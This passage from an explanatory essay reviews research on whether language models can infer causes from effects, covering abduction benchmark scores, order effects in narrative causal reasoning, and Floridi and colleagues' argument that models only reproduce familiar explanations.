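| Llama-3-70B, eight examples | 88% | 63% | 83% | 86% |

GPT-4 found most of the explanations without examples, and its low overall score comes mainly from the problems whose answer was "neither". For example, such a problem might give the rule that everyone who is smiling had a fun time, and the observation that certain people are smiling. They must have had a fun time, but the test counts this answer as wrong because the rule doesn't make the fun an explanation of the smiling. A model that chose this answer would have confused what follows from the evidence with what explains it. That is a mistake in abduction, but it doesn't mean the model is unable to infer a cause from an effect.

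Given eight examples, Llama-3-70B found available explanations slightly more often than available conclusions. The same examples made GPT-4 worse at abduction and much better at deduction, so the results depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Both models are old, and the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023. Abe and colleagues had expected abduction to be easier because it is closer to everyday reasoning. They suggest that abduction in this formal style may be rare in the training data.

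GPT-4 also did better when the rule agreed with common beliefs. Without examples, it solved 47% of these abduction problems and 35% of those whose rule contradicted common beliefs. What a model learned in training can make it harder for the model to apply an unusual rule in the prompt.

Models seem to do better with everyday stories. Floridi and colleagues report that models often come close to human performance when choosing the best explanation of a short narrative from a list. In their 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on a much wider range of material, with nine datasets that range from everyday explanations to medical diagnosis, formal logic and detective puzzles. They conclude that the models' strengths and limitations vary with the complexity of the task, and criticise many existing benchmarks as structurally shallow. They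 also warn that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a model has inferred an explanation. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may choose the right answer only because it sounds more natural than the others.

### Stories told in reverse

The order in which a story presents events can also mislead a model that has the whole story in its context. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, started with randomly generated events and decided which caused which. They had a language model write these up as stories, with causes either before or after their effects, and then asked models about the causal relations.

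The models relied on the order in which the story mentioned the events. If a story says that the cellar flooded and then explains that a pipe had burst, a model using this shortcut would take the flood as the cause of the burst pipe. The shortcut works well for stories told in order but fails when the outcome comes first, which is when a reader most needs to distinguish the order of events from the order in which the text mentions them.

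Yamin and colleagues also had the model extract a diagram of causes and effects from each story and answer from the diagram alone. It then did as well on the reversed stories as on the others, so it could find the right relations in a reversed story when it had to list them one by one. The improvement on reversed stories disappeared when the researchers gave the model the story along with the diagram. They conjecture that extracting the diagram forces the model to reason at greater length, and that the model returns to the shortcut when it is also given the story.

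This failure differs from the reversal curse because the models had all the facts they needed in context. It shows that order can affect in-context inference too. The test doesn't measure how often order misleads models in ordinary prose, where words such as "because" and "after" usually make the relation clear. The events in the test were also random, so the models could get little help from common sense.

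### Does the output only look like abduction?

Floridi and colleagues think a model only produces typical causes for typical effects, so they would not accept a correct explanation as evidence that it had inferred a cause. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil, then choose the battery. A mechanic might give the same answer, but in their view the model has only reproduced a familiar pattern of explanation, which usually ends with the most likely cause. People mistake the result for reasoning, partly because chatbots are designed to feel like conversation partners.

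They offer this as a philosophical argument with examples and did no experiments of their own, but others' experiments can test its consequences. If models only repeat typical explanations, they should do badly when the right explanation is unusual or new. The confusion of Ankara with Istanbul fits this prediction well, as do GPT-4's weaker performance with rules that contradict common beliefs and Yamin and colleagues' finding that models fall back on the usual order of cause and effect.

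The model can't have been repeating a familiar explanation when it identified City 50337 as Paris, because no text had linked that number to the city. The same is true of the invented functions. Floridi and colleagues could reply that the models combined learned associations in a new way, and they accept that models can recombine what they know and perform a kind of statistical inference. But if this process can find a cause that nobody has stated, calling it association doesn't show that models can't infer causes from effects.

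Floridi and colleagues also use the term "over-abduction" for a model's tendency to offer an explanation when it should say that it doesn't know. GPT-4's score of 0% on the abduction problems whose answer was "neither" seems to fit this description, but GPT-4 also chose a definite conclusion in more than half of the deduction problems that had no definite conclusion, so the tendency isn't limited to explanations. Eight examples raised Llama-3-70B's score on the abduction problems from 1% to 63%, which suggests that at least part of the tendency depends on how well the model understands the task.

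Floridi and colleagues' claim that models don't verify explanations is stronger. A model without tools can't inspect the car or test its battery. It can compare a candidate answer with other facts it has learned, as the model trained to search for the invented celebrities did, but this won't correct anything false it has learned. Floridi and colleagues think people should do the checking, and that models are useful for suggesting hypotheses a person might have missed.

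No test of a model's answers could settle the rest of the disagreement, because Floridi and colleagues distinguish the answers from the process that produced them. They count reasoning models as token predictors that write hidden notes to themselves, and say that adding an "abduction engine" to a future model would support their view by showing that the model needed one. Evidence against their view would have to come from inside the network. Imran and colleagues suggest looking for which of two processes a model uses. It might infer a behaviour such as "answers in German" and then look up the chatbot that has it, or the German replies might activate the chatbot's name directly through association. They argue that only the two-step process would let a model work out which chatbot could not have written the replies.
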